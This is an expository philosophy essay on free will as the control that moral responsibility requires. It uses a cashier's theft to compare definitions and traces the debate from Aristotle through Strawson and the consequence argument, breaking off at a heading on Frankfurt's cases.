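# Free Will as the Control That Moral Accountability Requires

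## The terms: free will, moral responsibility and accountability

Free will is the traditional name for an important kind of control over one's own choices and actions. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is, whether anyone has it, and whether anyone could have it if the past settles everything that comes later. Many now define free will as whatever control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it, usually meaning that other people may fairly blame or credit her for it. Others object that this definition treats several questions with separate answers as one.

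An invented case helps to keep those questions apart. Mara is a cashier. One evening she closes the shop on her own, takes 200 euros from the till and goes home with the money. Someone who wonders whether she acted with free will might have any of these in mind:

1. Was she able to leave the money where it was?
2. Was she the source of the act?
3. Does the theft show what she values?
4. May others demand better of her, and resent her for failing to do better?
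5. Does she deserve to suffer for it, apart from any good that her suffering would do?

The answers can differ. Suppose Mara's brother has worked on her for months, until she wants the money as badly as he does. She may still be able to leave it, but it is less clear that the theft has its source in her. A four-year-old who empties the till shows what he cares about, but hardly anyone would resent him as they would resent Mara. The shop's owner might be furious with Mara and believe he has every right to be, without thinking her suffering would be good in itself.

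Philosophers call an act attributable to a person if it is hers in a way that shows what she values or what she is like. She is accountable for it if others may make moral demands of her and resent, blame or sanction her when she fails to meet them. She is answerable for it, a milder form of responsibility, if they may ask for her reasons. Basic desert is deserving blame or praise just for having knowingly done the act, whatever good or harm the blame or praise does.

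### Two definitions

On the ability definition, people have free will if they are able, at least sometimes, to act otherwise than they do, so the question of whether Mara could have left the money is about free will. The definition's best-known defender is the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, used "free will" as a label for the thesis that we have this ability. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, recalled that students in the 1960s learned the term in much this way. He regards the definition as an abbreviation, which cannot be mistaken, and complains that later philosophers took it for a failed analysis of some concept that the words "free will" express. He doubts that there is such a concept. The one clear everyday use he finds is in the phrase "of her own free will", which rules out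 only coercion. In that sense, Mara took the money of her own free will if nobody threatened her.

Van Inwagen has also grown wary of the words "could have done otherwise". "Mara could have left the money" may mean that leaving it was in her power, or only that things might have turned out that way, as when someone tells a careless colleague "you could have ended my career". The ability definition concerns what was in her power, so he now recommends "was able to".

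There is nothing about blame in any of this. Someone might establish that Mara was able to leave the money and still have to work out whether anyone may resent her. The responsibility definition begins at the other end, with the resentment:

S has free will regarding an action A if and only if S has the control over A that being accountable for A requires.

The reason for requiring control is fairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Free Will* (2002, revised 2022), Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin point out that blame disposes people to rebuke a wrongdoer, shun her or withdraw their good will, and that it would seem unfair to treat her this way unless the act was up to her. "Up to her" could mean that she was able to do something else, or that she was the source of what she did. Many philosophers try to settle the meaning by asking what kind of control moral responsibility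 requires, and some define free will as the strongest control condition on moral responsibility, "whatever that turns out to be".

The responsibility definition identifies free will by its role in ethics and leaves open what plays that role. Biochemists similarly used the term "antiscorbutic factor" for whatever in lemons prevented scurvy, before anyone had isolated vitamin C. Free will may be the ability to leave the money, being the source of the theft, or being able to recognize and act on the reasons against stealing. It could also turn out that nothing plays the role, in which case nobody has free will. Michael McKenna and D. Justin Coates, in the 2015 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), offer the definition as a "theory-neutral point of departure" but add that it is far too lean to stop at.

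This definition is now common well beyond specialist papers on ethics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that philosophers typically understand free will this way. A research review published by the John Templeton Foundation (2020) comes close to the same definition, describing a person with free will as having the control that makes her an apt target of responsibility practices.

The two definitions make different claims true by definition. "Mara has no free will regarding the theft, but she is accountable for it" is a bold thesis if free will is the ability to act otherwise, but a contradiction under the responsibility definition. Van Inwagen believes that nobody is morally responsible for anything unless she was at some time able to act otherwise than she did. Given how he uses the terms, he has to argue for this, and most of his 2025 paper is about that argument. A philosopher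 who adopts the responsibility definition doesn't have to argue that responsibility requires free will, but does have to argue about whether free will involves the ability to act otherwise.

### "Responsible" in other senses

The word "responsible" has several uses that have little to do with accountability. As a cashier, Mara is responsible for the till, a duty she had before she stole anything. She is also responsible for the missing 200 euros, meaning that their absence is her fault. Van Inwagen illustrates the same ambiguity with a father who is responsible for his daughter's education and one who is responsible for his daughter's *poor* education. He recalls a historian of science, a fierce opponent of belief in free will, who protested that his parents had taught him responsibility. They had taught him to recognize his obligations, which is responsibility as duty. If free will matters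 here at all, it matters to responsibility as fault.

Causing something is different from being morally responsible for it. Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* (2022) observes that Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the destruction of New Orleans, and that an infant who is sick on someone's favorite shirt is responsible for ruining it, though nobody could sensibly blame either. Adults who are capable of being at fault can also cause harm without being to blame. Matthew Talbert's *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but her ignorance may clear her of blame. People can also have to pay for a loss without being blamed for it, since a court can order compensation for an injury that nobody intended. Caruso and Pereboom,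 who deny that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, have no objection to keeping that part of the law.

Ignorance keeps the person at the switch from being accountable, which marks a limit on what the definition of responsibility covers. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), describes the usual view that responsibility has two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person controlled the act. The knowledge condition requires that she was aware of what she was doing, and philosophers have proposed four things she might need to be aware of: the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it.

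Suppose the owner promised to leave Mara's wages in the till, and she takes the 200 euros believing they are hers. She has as much control over what she does as in the original case, but she doesn't know that she is taking someone else's money. It would be unfair to resent her unless the mistake was her fault, say because she ignored a note on top of the cash. On the usual view, she therefore has free will regarding the act but is not accountable for it. The responsibility definition allows this because it equates free will with the control that accountability requires, and accountability requires more than control.

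According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers, among them Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, count knowledge as a component of control. The boundary between the two is therefore not entirely secure. Anyone who combines their view with the responsibility definition seems bound to conclude that the Mara who mistook the money for her wages lacked free will in taking it. This is odd, because she counted out the banknotes herself.

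### Determinism and the main positions

Most of the controversy over free will has concerned determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If determinism is true, a complete description of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws, entails that Mara takes the money this evening. Her deliberation could still have an effect, because her decision would be one of the steps leading from that past to the theft. Kadri Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003, revised 2022), warns against following older writers in equating determinism with the thesis that every event has a cause. If the laws give only probabilities, an event can have causes that made it likely without making it inevitable.

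Physics has not settled whether determinism is true. According to Pereboom's *Free Will* (2022), some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as the theory that particles spontaneously collapse into definite positions, make the world indeterministic, while others, such as David Bohm's and the many-worlds theory, keep it deterministic. Even if particles behave indeterministically, the indeterminism might almost vanish at the level of neurons. If the causes of every action made that action 99.9 percent probable, people would be in practically the same position as if determinism were true.

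Determinism appears to threaten both the ability to act otherwise and being the source of one's acts. If only one future is possible, given the past and the laws, then a future in which Mara leaves the money is not possible. And if conditions sufficient for the theft were in place before she was born, she is at most an intermediate source of it. In the introduction to *Thinking about Free Will* (2017), van Inwagen retells his argument about ability using Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who will in fact stay in prison. If she is able to escape, she is able to bring about a future in which she escapes. Any such future must break with the actual past, continue a different past that differs from ours all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Van Inwagen argues that Alice can bring about none of these, so she is not able to escape.

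Some philosophers reply that being able to do something is less demanding than this, and that a person may be able to do what the past and the laws ensure she will not do. Others let the argument about ability stand and deny that accountability takes the ability to act otherwise. The names for the positions date from a time when these two replies seemed to defend the same thing, and each name now has two meanings:

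| Position | With the ability definition | With the responsibility definition |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | People could be able to act otherwise even if determinism is true | People could have the control that accountability requires even if determinism is true |
| Incompatibilism | If determinism is true, nobody is able to act otherwise | If determinism is true, nobody has the control that accountability requires |
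| Libertarianism | Incompatibilism is true, and people are sometimes able to act otherwise | Incompatibilism is true, and people sometimes have that control |
| Hard determinism | Incompatibilism and determinism are both true, so nobody is able to act otherwise | Incompatibilism and determinism are both true, so nobody has that control |

Hard determinism has few defenders now, partly because few philosophers would commit to determinism. Its successor is free will skepticism, the view that people lack the control that basic desert requires. Most skeptics think such control is unlikely or impossible whether or not determinism is true, which complicates the term "incompatibilism". If free will is impossible, then it is trivially impossible in a deterministic world, for reasons unrelated to determinism. Vihvelin therefore reserves "incompatibilism" for the view that free will is possible, but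 never in a deterministic world, and calls the view that creatures like us could not have it in any world "impossibilism".

Pereboom notes that philosophers have also used "free will" to mean the ability to act without being determined by causes beyond one's control, or the ability to act in response to reasons. He sets both definitions aside because he thinks a useful definition should pick out something the parties disagree about. Nearly everyone grants that people can respond to reasons, and no compatibilist could accept a definition that requires the absence of determination. The parties do disagree about the ability to act otherwise and about the control that responsibility requires, although Pereboom thinks they disagree about that control only if the responsibility involves basic desert.

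The choice between the two definitions determines whether a discovery about what people are able to do could by itself show that they lack free will, or whether that conclusion would also depend on what fair blame requires. It also determines whether a self-described compatibilist and a self-described incompatibilist are contradicting each other.

John Martin Fischer's position, semicompatibilism, is that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. This makes him a compatibilist under the responsibility definition, but he could still be an incompatibilist under the ability definition. Vihvelin remarks that "a change in definitions has crept into the literature", and the change makes even simple counts of philosophers' views hard to interpret. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers.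 The results page for one question, PhilPapers' *Free will*, records 1,758 respondents. Of the three views offered, 59 percent accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism and 11 percent the view that there is no free will. Compatibilism also drew 59 percent in the 2009 round, and van Inwagen commented that a great many self-described compatibilists do not reject what he calls incompatibilism. In his view, they think the ability to act otherwise is no longer interesting because responsibility does not need it. The 59 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many philosophers believe that Mara, in a deterministic world, was able to leave the money in the till.

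## Before 1960: freedom judged by praise, blame and punishment

The responsibility definition is fairly new, but philosophers tied freedom to responsibility long before that. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility finds the connection already in Homer, where men and gods are fair targets of blame, and some escape blame because something undermined their control. Carlo Natali, in the journal Argumenta's 2025 collection on the history of free will, argues that Greek poets and lawgivers raised the question of responsibility first, and that philosophers took it up from them, often to disagree.

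### Aristotle on voluntary action

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts from the observation that people praise and blame only what is voluntary, and pardon or even pity what is not. He adds that legislators need the distinction too, because they hand out honours and punishments. He names two things that make an act involuntary, force and ignorance.

Aristotle counts a movement as forced only when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone away. A man who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in ordinary circumstances, but at that moment he chooses to, and the movement starts in him. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary. The same goes for someone who does a shameful thing because a tyrant holds his parents and children. People may praise, blame or pardon him, depending on what he did and what he stood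 to lose. Temptation does not count as force. If pleasant and noble things compelled us, Aristotle argues, every act would be compulsory, since everyone acts for the sake of such things.

For Aristotle, ignorance excuses an act only when it concerns the particular circumstances. His examples include a man who lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it works, and one who thinks a sharp spear has a button on its point. The person must also regret the act on learning the truth. Ignorance of right and wrong is no excuse, nor is ignorance that is the person's own fault. Some lawgivers doubled the penalty for drunken offenders because they had the power to stay sober.

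For Aristotle, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances, as Mara's theft does. If she had innocently mistaken the 200 euros for her wages and been sorry when she found out, he would say she took the owner's money involuntarily.

This resembles the responsibility definition, because it identifies a kind of action by when praise and blame are appropriate. But "voluntary" covers knowledge as well as control. Aristotle also says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, since choice is a desire, reached by deliberating, for something in one's power. The four-year-old who empties the till acts voluntarily, so accountability requires more than voluntary action.

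Susanne Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nichomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, notes that Aristotle has no expression for moral responsibility. She imagines Greeks praising an adolescent for beauty or blaming a slave for a broken vessel. The speaker may only be expressing pleasure or annoyance, or trying to get the behaviour repeated or stopped. On her reading, Aristotle reaches moral responsibility through choice, which connects an act to the agent's character and so makes the agent responsible for it as something noble or base.

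Aristotle says that anyone who has the power to do something also has the power to refrain from it, which sounds like the ability definition. Bobzien argues that he had in mind the alternatives a person needs to deliberate, since nobody deliberates about the only thing she can do. The text leaves open whether a person's character and circumstances together determine what she does. Bobzien thinks it gives little support to the theory of undetermined free choice that interpreters have attributed to Aristotle since antiquity.

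Aristotle is also not entirely clear about why blame suits voluntary acts. He says that legislators punish as though they meant to deter, and that nobody tries to persuade a man not to be hungry, because it would do no good. This suggests that blame is appropriate where it can change what people do. But he also speaks of legislators taking vengeance on wrongdoers, and scholars disagree about whether he thought blame was justified because wrongdoers deserve it or because it improves them.

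Aristotle rejects the excuse that someone is simply a careless person, because people make themselves careless by living slackly. He compares them to a man who cannot call back a stone he has thrown, though it was in his power not to throw it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* finds this argument neat but unconvincing, because Aristotle himself stressed the importance of upbringing, and many vices take hold in childhood, before a person can deliberate well enough to avoid them.

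### What is up to us, and mastery of oneself

The Stoics, whose school arose in Athens around 300 BCE, believed that prior causes determine every human choice but that some actions are still "up to us". Chrysippus was their ablest defender on this point. As O'Connor and Franklin explain his position, an action is up to you when it comes about through you, meaning that your own choice, based on how you see the options, determines it and no outside circumstance compels you. For Chrysippus, a person can therefore be responsible for a choice that prior causes determined, depending on how they determined it. Mara saw the money, thought about what it would buy and took it, so the theft came about through her even if it was bound to happen.

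Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later commentator on Aristotle, rejected this. He held that a person who acts freely could either act or not act, given her character and everything else that shapes her choice. Many scholars regard him as the first unambiguous libertarian. He and Chrysippus both tried to explain what makes an action up to someone, but they disagreed about whether any action could be up to someone if determinism is true.

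Augustine (354–430) connected free will to a theological problem. If God made the world and there is evil in it, God may seem to be at fault. Augustine answered that evil comes from creatures' misuse of their freedom. He thought the will determines itself, in that nothing outside it fixes its choice, though scholars disagree about whether he also thought it free from determination by the person's own psychology. He linked free choice in this sense to sin and held that it settles who is to blame.

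Augustine also wrote of "true freedom", in which the will is in line with the good. He believed that since the fall of the first human beings, disordered desires can keep a person from wholeheartedly willing what is good, sometimes for years, and that only God's grace can bring about true freedom. This idea of freedom goes back to Plato's *Republic*, where the soul has a rational, a spirited and an appetitive part. In a wise person reason guides, spirit supports it and the appetites obey. Without this order a person is a slave to passion, and freedom is the self-mastery she gains by becoming wise, brave and temperate.

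Self-mastery is a good condition of the soul, but it has little to do with who is open to blame. Suppose Mara knew that she should leave the money but gave in to her craving and took it. Plato would call her unfree, but nobody would conclude that the shop's owner is wrong to resent her. If accountability required self-mastery, wrongdoers would usually not be accountable, because their wrongdoing would show that they lacked self-mastery.

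The Glasgow philosopher C. A. Campbell objected to idealist philosophers who equated free will with a rational will obedient to the moral law. In *Has the Self "Free Will"?*, Campbell (1957) granted that this is an intelligible use of "free", but argued that the idealists were talking about something other than the freedom responsibility presupposes, which people must have when they will badly as much as when they will well. The same seems true of Leibniz, at least as Gianfranco Mormino reads him in the Argumenta collection. Leibniz thought freedom was a perfection that consists in acting according to reason. The possibility of acting otherwise explains how people can go wrong, but it is not what makes them free.

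### Divine judgement as the test

Medieval theologians asked how God could justly send people to heaven or hell if he had always known what they would do. Early modern philosophers took up the question, and many thought morality itself depended on the answer. According to O'Connor and Franklin, they reasoned that vice often benefits people more than virtue in this life, so people need the prospect of a final judgement if they are to do right when it is against their interests. A just God would judge them by how they had used their free will. Without free will there could be no such judgement, and people would have little reason to do right against their own interests.

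Leibniz is again an exception. According to Mormino, he thought moral responsibility did not require free will, and even that the idea of free will might make divine justice harder to understand.

Most of the others agreed that an adequate account of free will must make free agents morally responsible, or fit subjects for punishment. Critics could therefore attack an account by describing someone who is free according to it but clearly not responsible. Philosophers still argue this way. But they can use responsibility to test an account of free will without defining free will by it, just as a chemist can test for acids with litmus paper without thinking that "acid" means whatever turns litmus red.

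The dominant account in English-language philosophy was compatibilist. Thomas Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to action. David Hume described it as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". On this view, Mara was free because nothing outside her stopped her from doing what she wanted. She could have left the money, in the sense that she would have left it if she had wanted to more strongly. Both claims can be true even if determinism is true.

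The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in 1788 that this leaves out what caused Mara to want or decide as she did. He argued that every decision must have a cause, which is either the person who decides or some other being. If the person caused it, "he was free in that action, and it is justly imputed to him". If another being caused it, directly or through instruments under his control, the act and the blame belong to that being. In Reid's view, if Mara's brother had caused her decision rather than merely urged it, the theft would be his.

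In this passage, Reid connects freedom with just blame but doesn't define one by the other. He holds that a person is free if she caused the determination of her will, and that others may therefore justly impute the act to her. Someone who disagreed with him about when blame is just could still accept what he meant by "free".

John Locke thought that demanding a free will in addition to free action led to a regress. Asking whether a man is at liberty to will is asking whether he "can will what he wills", and anyone who takes the question seriously needs a second act of will to settle the first, and a third to settle the second. Hobbes complained that making the agent, rather than his motives, the cause of action removes him from the natural order. Hume argued against his opponents that responsibility requires actions to have causes in the agent's character. As Lorenzo Greco explains in the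 Argumenta collection, Hume traced responsibility to the approval and disapproval people feel when an action reveals someone's lasting traits. An action with no cause in Mara's character would reveal nothing about her, so there would be nothing to resent her for. Reid and Hume both judged freedom by responsibility, but they reached opposite conclusions about causation because they disagreed about what makes blame fitting.

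According to Pereboom's article in the same collection, Immanuel Kant thought that no evidence could establish that people can begin actions independently of natural causes. He thought they may still believe they have this power, because moral deliberation and holding people responsible make sense only if they do.

### Schlick, Smart and Campbell

Moritz Schlick belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who regarded much of metaphysics as confusion about language. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930) he called the amount written on free will "one of the greatest scandals of philosophy" and credited Hume with having already settled the matter. As Sofia Bonicalzi reconstructs his argument in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?* (2024), civil laws compel people by threatening to punish them for acting on contrary desires, while laws of nature only describe what happens. Astronomy,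 for example, does not force the planets along their orbits. Freedom is the opposite of compulsion, so being subject to natural laws does not make a person unfree.

This would not save responsibility if responsibility required more than the absence of compulsion, so Schlick also gave an account of responsibility, in a chapter called "When Is a Man Responsible?". He regarded punishment for its own sake as a survival of revenge. He thought punishment should educate, by changing the motives of the offender and of anyone else who might do the same. The responsible person is the one whose motives punishment should act on. If Mara took the money because she wanted it, the prospect of losing her job may change what she does next time. If her brother held a gun to her head, he is the one to punish. Schlick ignored remoter causes, such as a great-grandparent from whom she inherited a weak character,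 because nobody can measure their contribution and they are usually out of reach. He also thought responsibility would make no sense without causation, because there is no point in trying to influence a choice that motives do not cause.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended an account of this kind in 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Schlick among those who think praise and blame are appropriate when they are likely to produce a desired change. On such accounts, being responsible means being open to useful influence. The control this requires is that a person's motives guide her conduct, and most adults plainly have it.

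Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, replied that Schlick had the wrong idea of responsibility. Schlick claimed to be describing how people ordinarily use the word, so Campbell produced cases in which his account and ordinary usage diverge:

- Punishing a dog that runs off with its master's chops may well improve its behaviour, but nobody holds the dog morally responsible.
- Historians hold the dead responsible, though no punishment can now reach them.
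- People blame a wrongdoer less if he had a terrible upbringing, though there is no reason to think his motives are any harder to influence.
- The public may need to restrain a sincere but muddled person who does harm out of a sense of duty, without thinking him wicked.

Bonicalzi defends Schlick against the objection about the dead by arguing that his theory requires only that punishment could in principle have influenced the person, not that anyone can still carry it out. Campbell had considered this reply and thought it gave up the essence of the theory, which was the control of future conduct. Even if the reply works, it does not answer the objection about the dog, whose master can influence its motives in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that utilitarian accounts of blame let us criticize a person only as we might criticize a cracked mug, because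 it is useful for everyone to know about the fault. The objections about the dog and the mug both assume that responsibility involves more than usefulness, perhaps desert. Some later forward-looking theorists deny this.

Campbell then turned to the claim that a responsible person "could have acted otherwise". G. E. Moore had suggested that this often means only that she would have acted otherwise if she had so chosen. Campbell allowed that this is sometimes relevant. We don't blame a man for missing an appointment at two if he broke his leg at one, since he would have missed it whatever he chose. But a liar could obviously have told the truth if he had chosen to, and we can still sensibly ask whether he could have chosen to. Campbell concluded that responsibility requires the ability to *choose* otherwise, in a sense that an unbroken chain of causes rules out.

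He supported this conclusion by arguing that logical analysis alone could not show what "could have acted otherwise" means, because the phrase had to be understood "in the context of the question of man's moral responsibility". His use of that context has a weakness. He appealed to ordinary judgements against Schlick, but when he found that unsophisticated people may mean no more by the phrase than Moore did, he dismissed them in favour of people who had reflected on science and theology.

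By 1957 he was stating the method outright. There are many sorts of human freedom, he said, and the traditional problem concerns the one that people recognize as a precondition of moral responsibility. This is close to the responsibility definition. He held that we must establish what that freedom is before asking whether anyone has it. He thought it requires that the person be the sole author of the act and able to choose otherwise. Since heredity and environment influence nearly every choice, he found such freedom only in the decision whether to make the moral effort needed to resist temptation. Mara's upbringing may have made the money harder to resist, but in his view it was wholly up to her how hard she tried.

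### Strawson's claim about the history

The British philosopher Galen Strawson claimed in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that, historically, worry about whether people are morally responsible "has been the main motor" of the discussion of free will. He was defending the relevance of an argument that nobody can be truly responsible for anything. By "true" responsibility he meant the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. According to the argument, people act as they do because of the way they are, and nobody can make herself the way she is without already having some earlier character to choose with. Strawson thought that Campbell's self that decides how hard to try doesn't avoid this problem, because that self also decides as it does because of how it is, or else by chance. He later made deserved blame part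 of his definition of free will.

He gave little historical evidence. He pointed to the Western religious tradition, supposed that Aristotle shared its idea of responsibility, and quoted Kant and Sartre on how people make themselves what they are. In a note he conceded that Robert Kane and Alfred Mele, in two of the best recent incompatibilist discussions, said relatively little about moral responsibility.

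The claim fits Augustine, Reid and Kant well, and it fits Schlick and Campbell, who agreed on almost nothing else. It is less secure if the responsibility driving the debate has to be the heaven-and-hell kind. Hume was concerned with people's approval and disapproval of one another's characters, and Schlick rejected retribution altogether. Aristotle is a doubtful case too. He held that people are responsible for their own characters, as Strawson's argument requires of truly responsible people, but the legislators' efforts to deter and encourage that he described are very different from eternal torment.

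Concerns other than responsibility also drove the debate. Leibniz and Spinoza held that everything must have a sufficient reason, and others wondered how anything could be contingent in a world that God had to make the best possible. These problems would arise even if people never blamed one another. Leonardo Moauro, in the Argumenta collection, takes Spinoza's deepest challenge to be that people cannot direct their actions by their idea of the good at all, which concerns human agency first and blame only as a result. Strawson could reply that such puzzles would have attracted far less attention if responsibility had not seemed to depend on them. That is plausible, and Campbell thought so too, but it only explains why people cared about free will. It doesn't show that they meant by it whatever responsibility requires.

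Historians also cannot settle the definition by finding out who first had the idea of free will. Albrecht Dihle traced it to Augustine, and Michael Frede to the Stoic Epictetus, about three centuries earlier. O'Connor and Franklin explain the disagreement by saying that the two scholars had different concepts in mind. Someone who adopts the responsibility definition can read Aristotle's chapters on voluntary action as an early contribution to the theory of free will, though Aristotle had no term for it, but will find that much of Plato's writing on freedom is about something else.

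## 1962 to 1998: responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Campbell and the compatibilists he criticized agreed that a responsible person could have acted otherwise, but disagreed about what "could have acted otherwise" means. According to Paul Russell, much of the free will debate in the first half of the twentieth century was about this disagreement, and it made little advance on what both sides had been saying for two centuries. Then P. F. Strawson explained responsibility by starting from resentment instead of freedom, and Harry Frankfurt described people who seem responsible for acts they could not have avoided. By 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had a detailed theory of responsibility that did not require the ability to act otherwise.

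### Strawson on resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson, the father of Galen Strawson, tried to reconcile two parties he called optimists and pessimists. The optimists, whose view resembled Schlick's, thought determinism did not threaten blame and punishment, because these practices usefully regulate behaviour whether or not determinism is true. The pessimists, like Campbell, replied that a wrongdoer must really deserve blame, and that deserving it requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that usefulness is the wrong sort of basis for blame. But he thought the right basis lay in ordinary human feeling, so nobody had to show that determinism is false.

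Strawson began with how much people mind what others think of them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent him in the same way. People resent the ill will or indifference behind an injury. Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude, along with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These attitudes rest on a demand that other people show us some goodwill or regard. People feel indignation when someone fails to meet this demand towards a third party, and guilt when they fail to meet it themselves. So when Mara takes the 200 euros, the shop's owner may resent her, a customer who hears of it may be indignant, and Mara may feel guilty. Strawson wrote that "the making of the demand *is* the proneness to such attitudes."

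People can stop resenting someone for two reasons. An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the person did not flout the demand for regard. If Mara mistook the money for her wages, the owner can still expect regard from her and conclude that she never failed to show it. An exemption, such as "he's only a child" or "his mind has been systematically perverted", suspends the demand. The owner does not expect of the four-year-old what he expects of Mara. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt person, in which they manage, treat, train or avoid him. They may pity or even love him, but they cannot resent him or really quarrel with him. People can also take this attitude towards a normal adult, out of curiosity or as a refuge from the strains of a relationship, though not for long.

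Strawson professed not to know what the thesis of determinism is. He thought he could still ask whether it would give everyone an excuse or an exemption, and he argued that it would do neither:

- Determinism does not imply that people never know what they are doing, or that they always have good reasons for the harm they cause. A world in which every injury had an excuse would be a world of universal goodwill.
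- No consistent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal, so determinism cannot exempt everyone on that ground.

He granted that the second answer might look too easy. Someone could still propose that determinism is a reason to take the objective attitude to everyone all the time, including normal adults. Strawson thought this "practically inconceivable", because people are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships for a theoretical conviction to dislodge that commitment. And when people do take the objective attitude, they don't do so because they believe in determinism. A child gradually becomes someone whom others can properly resent, but it would be grotesque to suppose that her behaviour gradually stops being determined.

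Strawson also answered the objection that giving up resentment might still be rational. He replied that the framework of such attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. If people could choose whether to keep it, they would have to weigh the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant to that choice. Optimists who accepted this could explain blame without "the obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism".

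Strawson's step about exemptions is the weakest. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that it treats being abnormal and being incapacitated as the same thing. Not everyone can be abnormal, but everyone could be incapacitated, for example if a disease left everyone blind. Skeptics about responsibility think that all normal adults lack a capacity that resentment presupposes, and this doesn't require anyone to be abnormal. To answer them, Strawson needed an account of the capacities that make a person a proper target of resentment, but he left only scattered remarks about having a sense of reality, being open to reasoning, having a moral sense and acting on conscious purposes.

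Interpreters often give more weight to the claim that people could not abandon the reactive attitudes. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Pamela Hieronymi doubts that this was Strawson's central argument, because it would not lead a reader to expect his two accusations that his opponent falls into a kind of contradiction. The claim also does not show that any particular instance of resentment is justified. In *Strawson's Way of Naturalizing Responsibility* (1992), Russell separated people's general proneness to resentment from its particular instances. Human nature may make the proneness permanent, and nobody has to justify that. But if we discovered that somebody had secretly controlled and conditioned everyone, we would still be prone to resentment, and every instance of it might be unjustified. In *Strawsonian Hard Determinism* (2024), Scott Hill goes further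 and argues that Strawson's deepest commitments fit, and even support, a hard determinism that leaves our practices of blaming as they are.

Strawson eventually gave up one of his arguments, in a little-read 1995 exchange with the Indian philosopher Rajendra Prasad that De Mesel (2022) describes in *Taking the Straight Path*. Strawson had argued that determinism does not make resentment inappropriate, because it does not imply any of the excuses or exemptions he listed. Prasad accepted that it implies none of them, but pointed out that determinism might make resentment inappropriate by itself, just as a bullet can kill without firing a second missile. Strawson could rule this out only by assuming that his list was complete, which was what he had to prove. He replied that Prasad was right and that the argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

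Strawson then conceded that an act is a proper subject for moral judgement only if the person could have acted otherwise. He took this to mean, roughly, that nothing compelled her, that she had the resources and opportunity to do something else, and that she knew what she was doing and chose it in light of her beliefs and preferences. He thought none of this conflicts with determinism. He therefore ended as a traditional compatibilist, who kept the ability to act otherwise and gave a modest account of it. But his 1962 lecture led many philosophers to understand being responsible as being a proper target of the reactive attitudes, which is close to what accountability now means. The claim that people can be responsible in this sense without being able to act otherwise came from Frankfurt.

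### The consequence argument

Frankfurt's target was the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act unless she could have done something else instead. He named it the principle of alternate possibilities. As Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, recalls, Frankfurt noted that all parties to the traditional debate had assumed it. Compatibilists could afford to do so as long as they were confident that determinism leaves people able to act otherwise. Van Inwagen's argument about the prisoner Alice attacks exactly that confidence. Philosophers call it the consequence argument, and for Mara it runs as follows:

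1. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before Mara was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that she takes the money this evening.
2. Mara has no choice about what the world was like before she was born.
3. She has no choice about what the laws of nature are.
4. If she has no choice about certain facts, and those facts entail another, she has no choice about that one either.
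5. So if determinism is true, Mara has no choice about taking the money, and could not have left it.

The principle of alternate possibilities then implies that Mara is not responsible for the theft. The same argument applies to everyone, so if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Some compatibilists resist step 4 with the conditional reading of "could", which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace to Hume and Moore. On this reading, "Mara could have left the money" means that she would have left it if she had wanted to, which can be true even if the past and the laws entail that she would not want to. Others resist step 3. Cyr (2017) explains in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* that "Humean" compatibilists think the laws of nature are only regularities in what happens, including what people do. On that view, we need not hold the laws fixed when asking what Mara is able to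 do. Neither reply has persuaded incompatibilists, who think the first misinterprets "could" and the second is wrong about what laws are.

Someone who rejects the principle of alternate possibilities can stay out of this dispute, because they can grant that Mara could not have left the money and still hold her responsible. Van Inwagen first published a version of the argument in the 1970s, after Frankfurt's paper, and the argument's force helps explain why that paper became so important.

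### Frankfurt's cases

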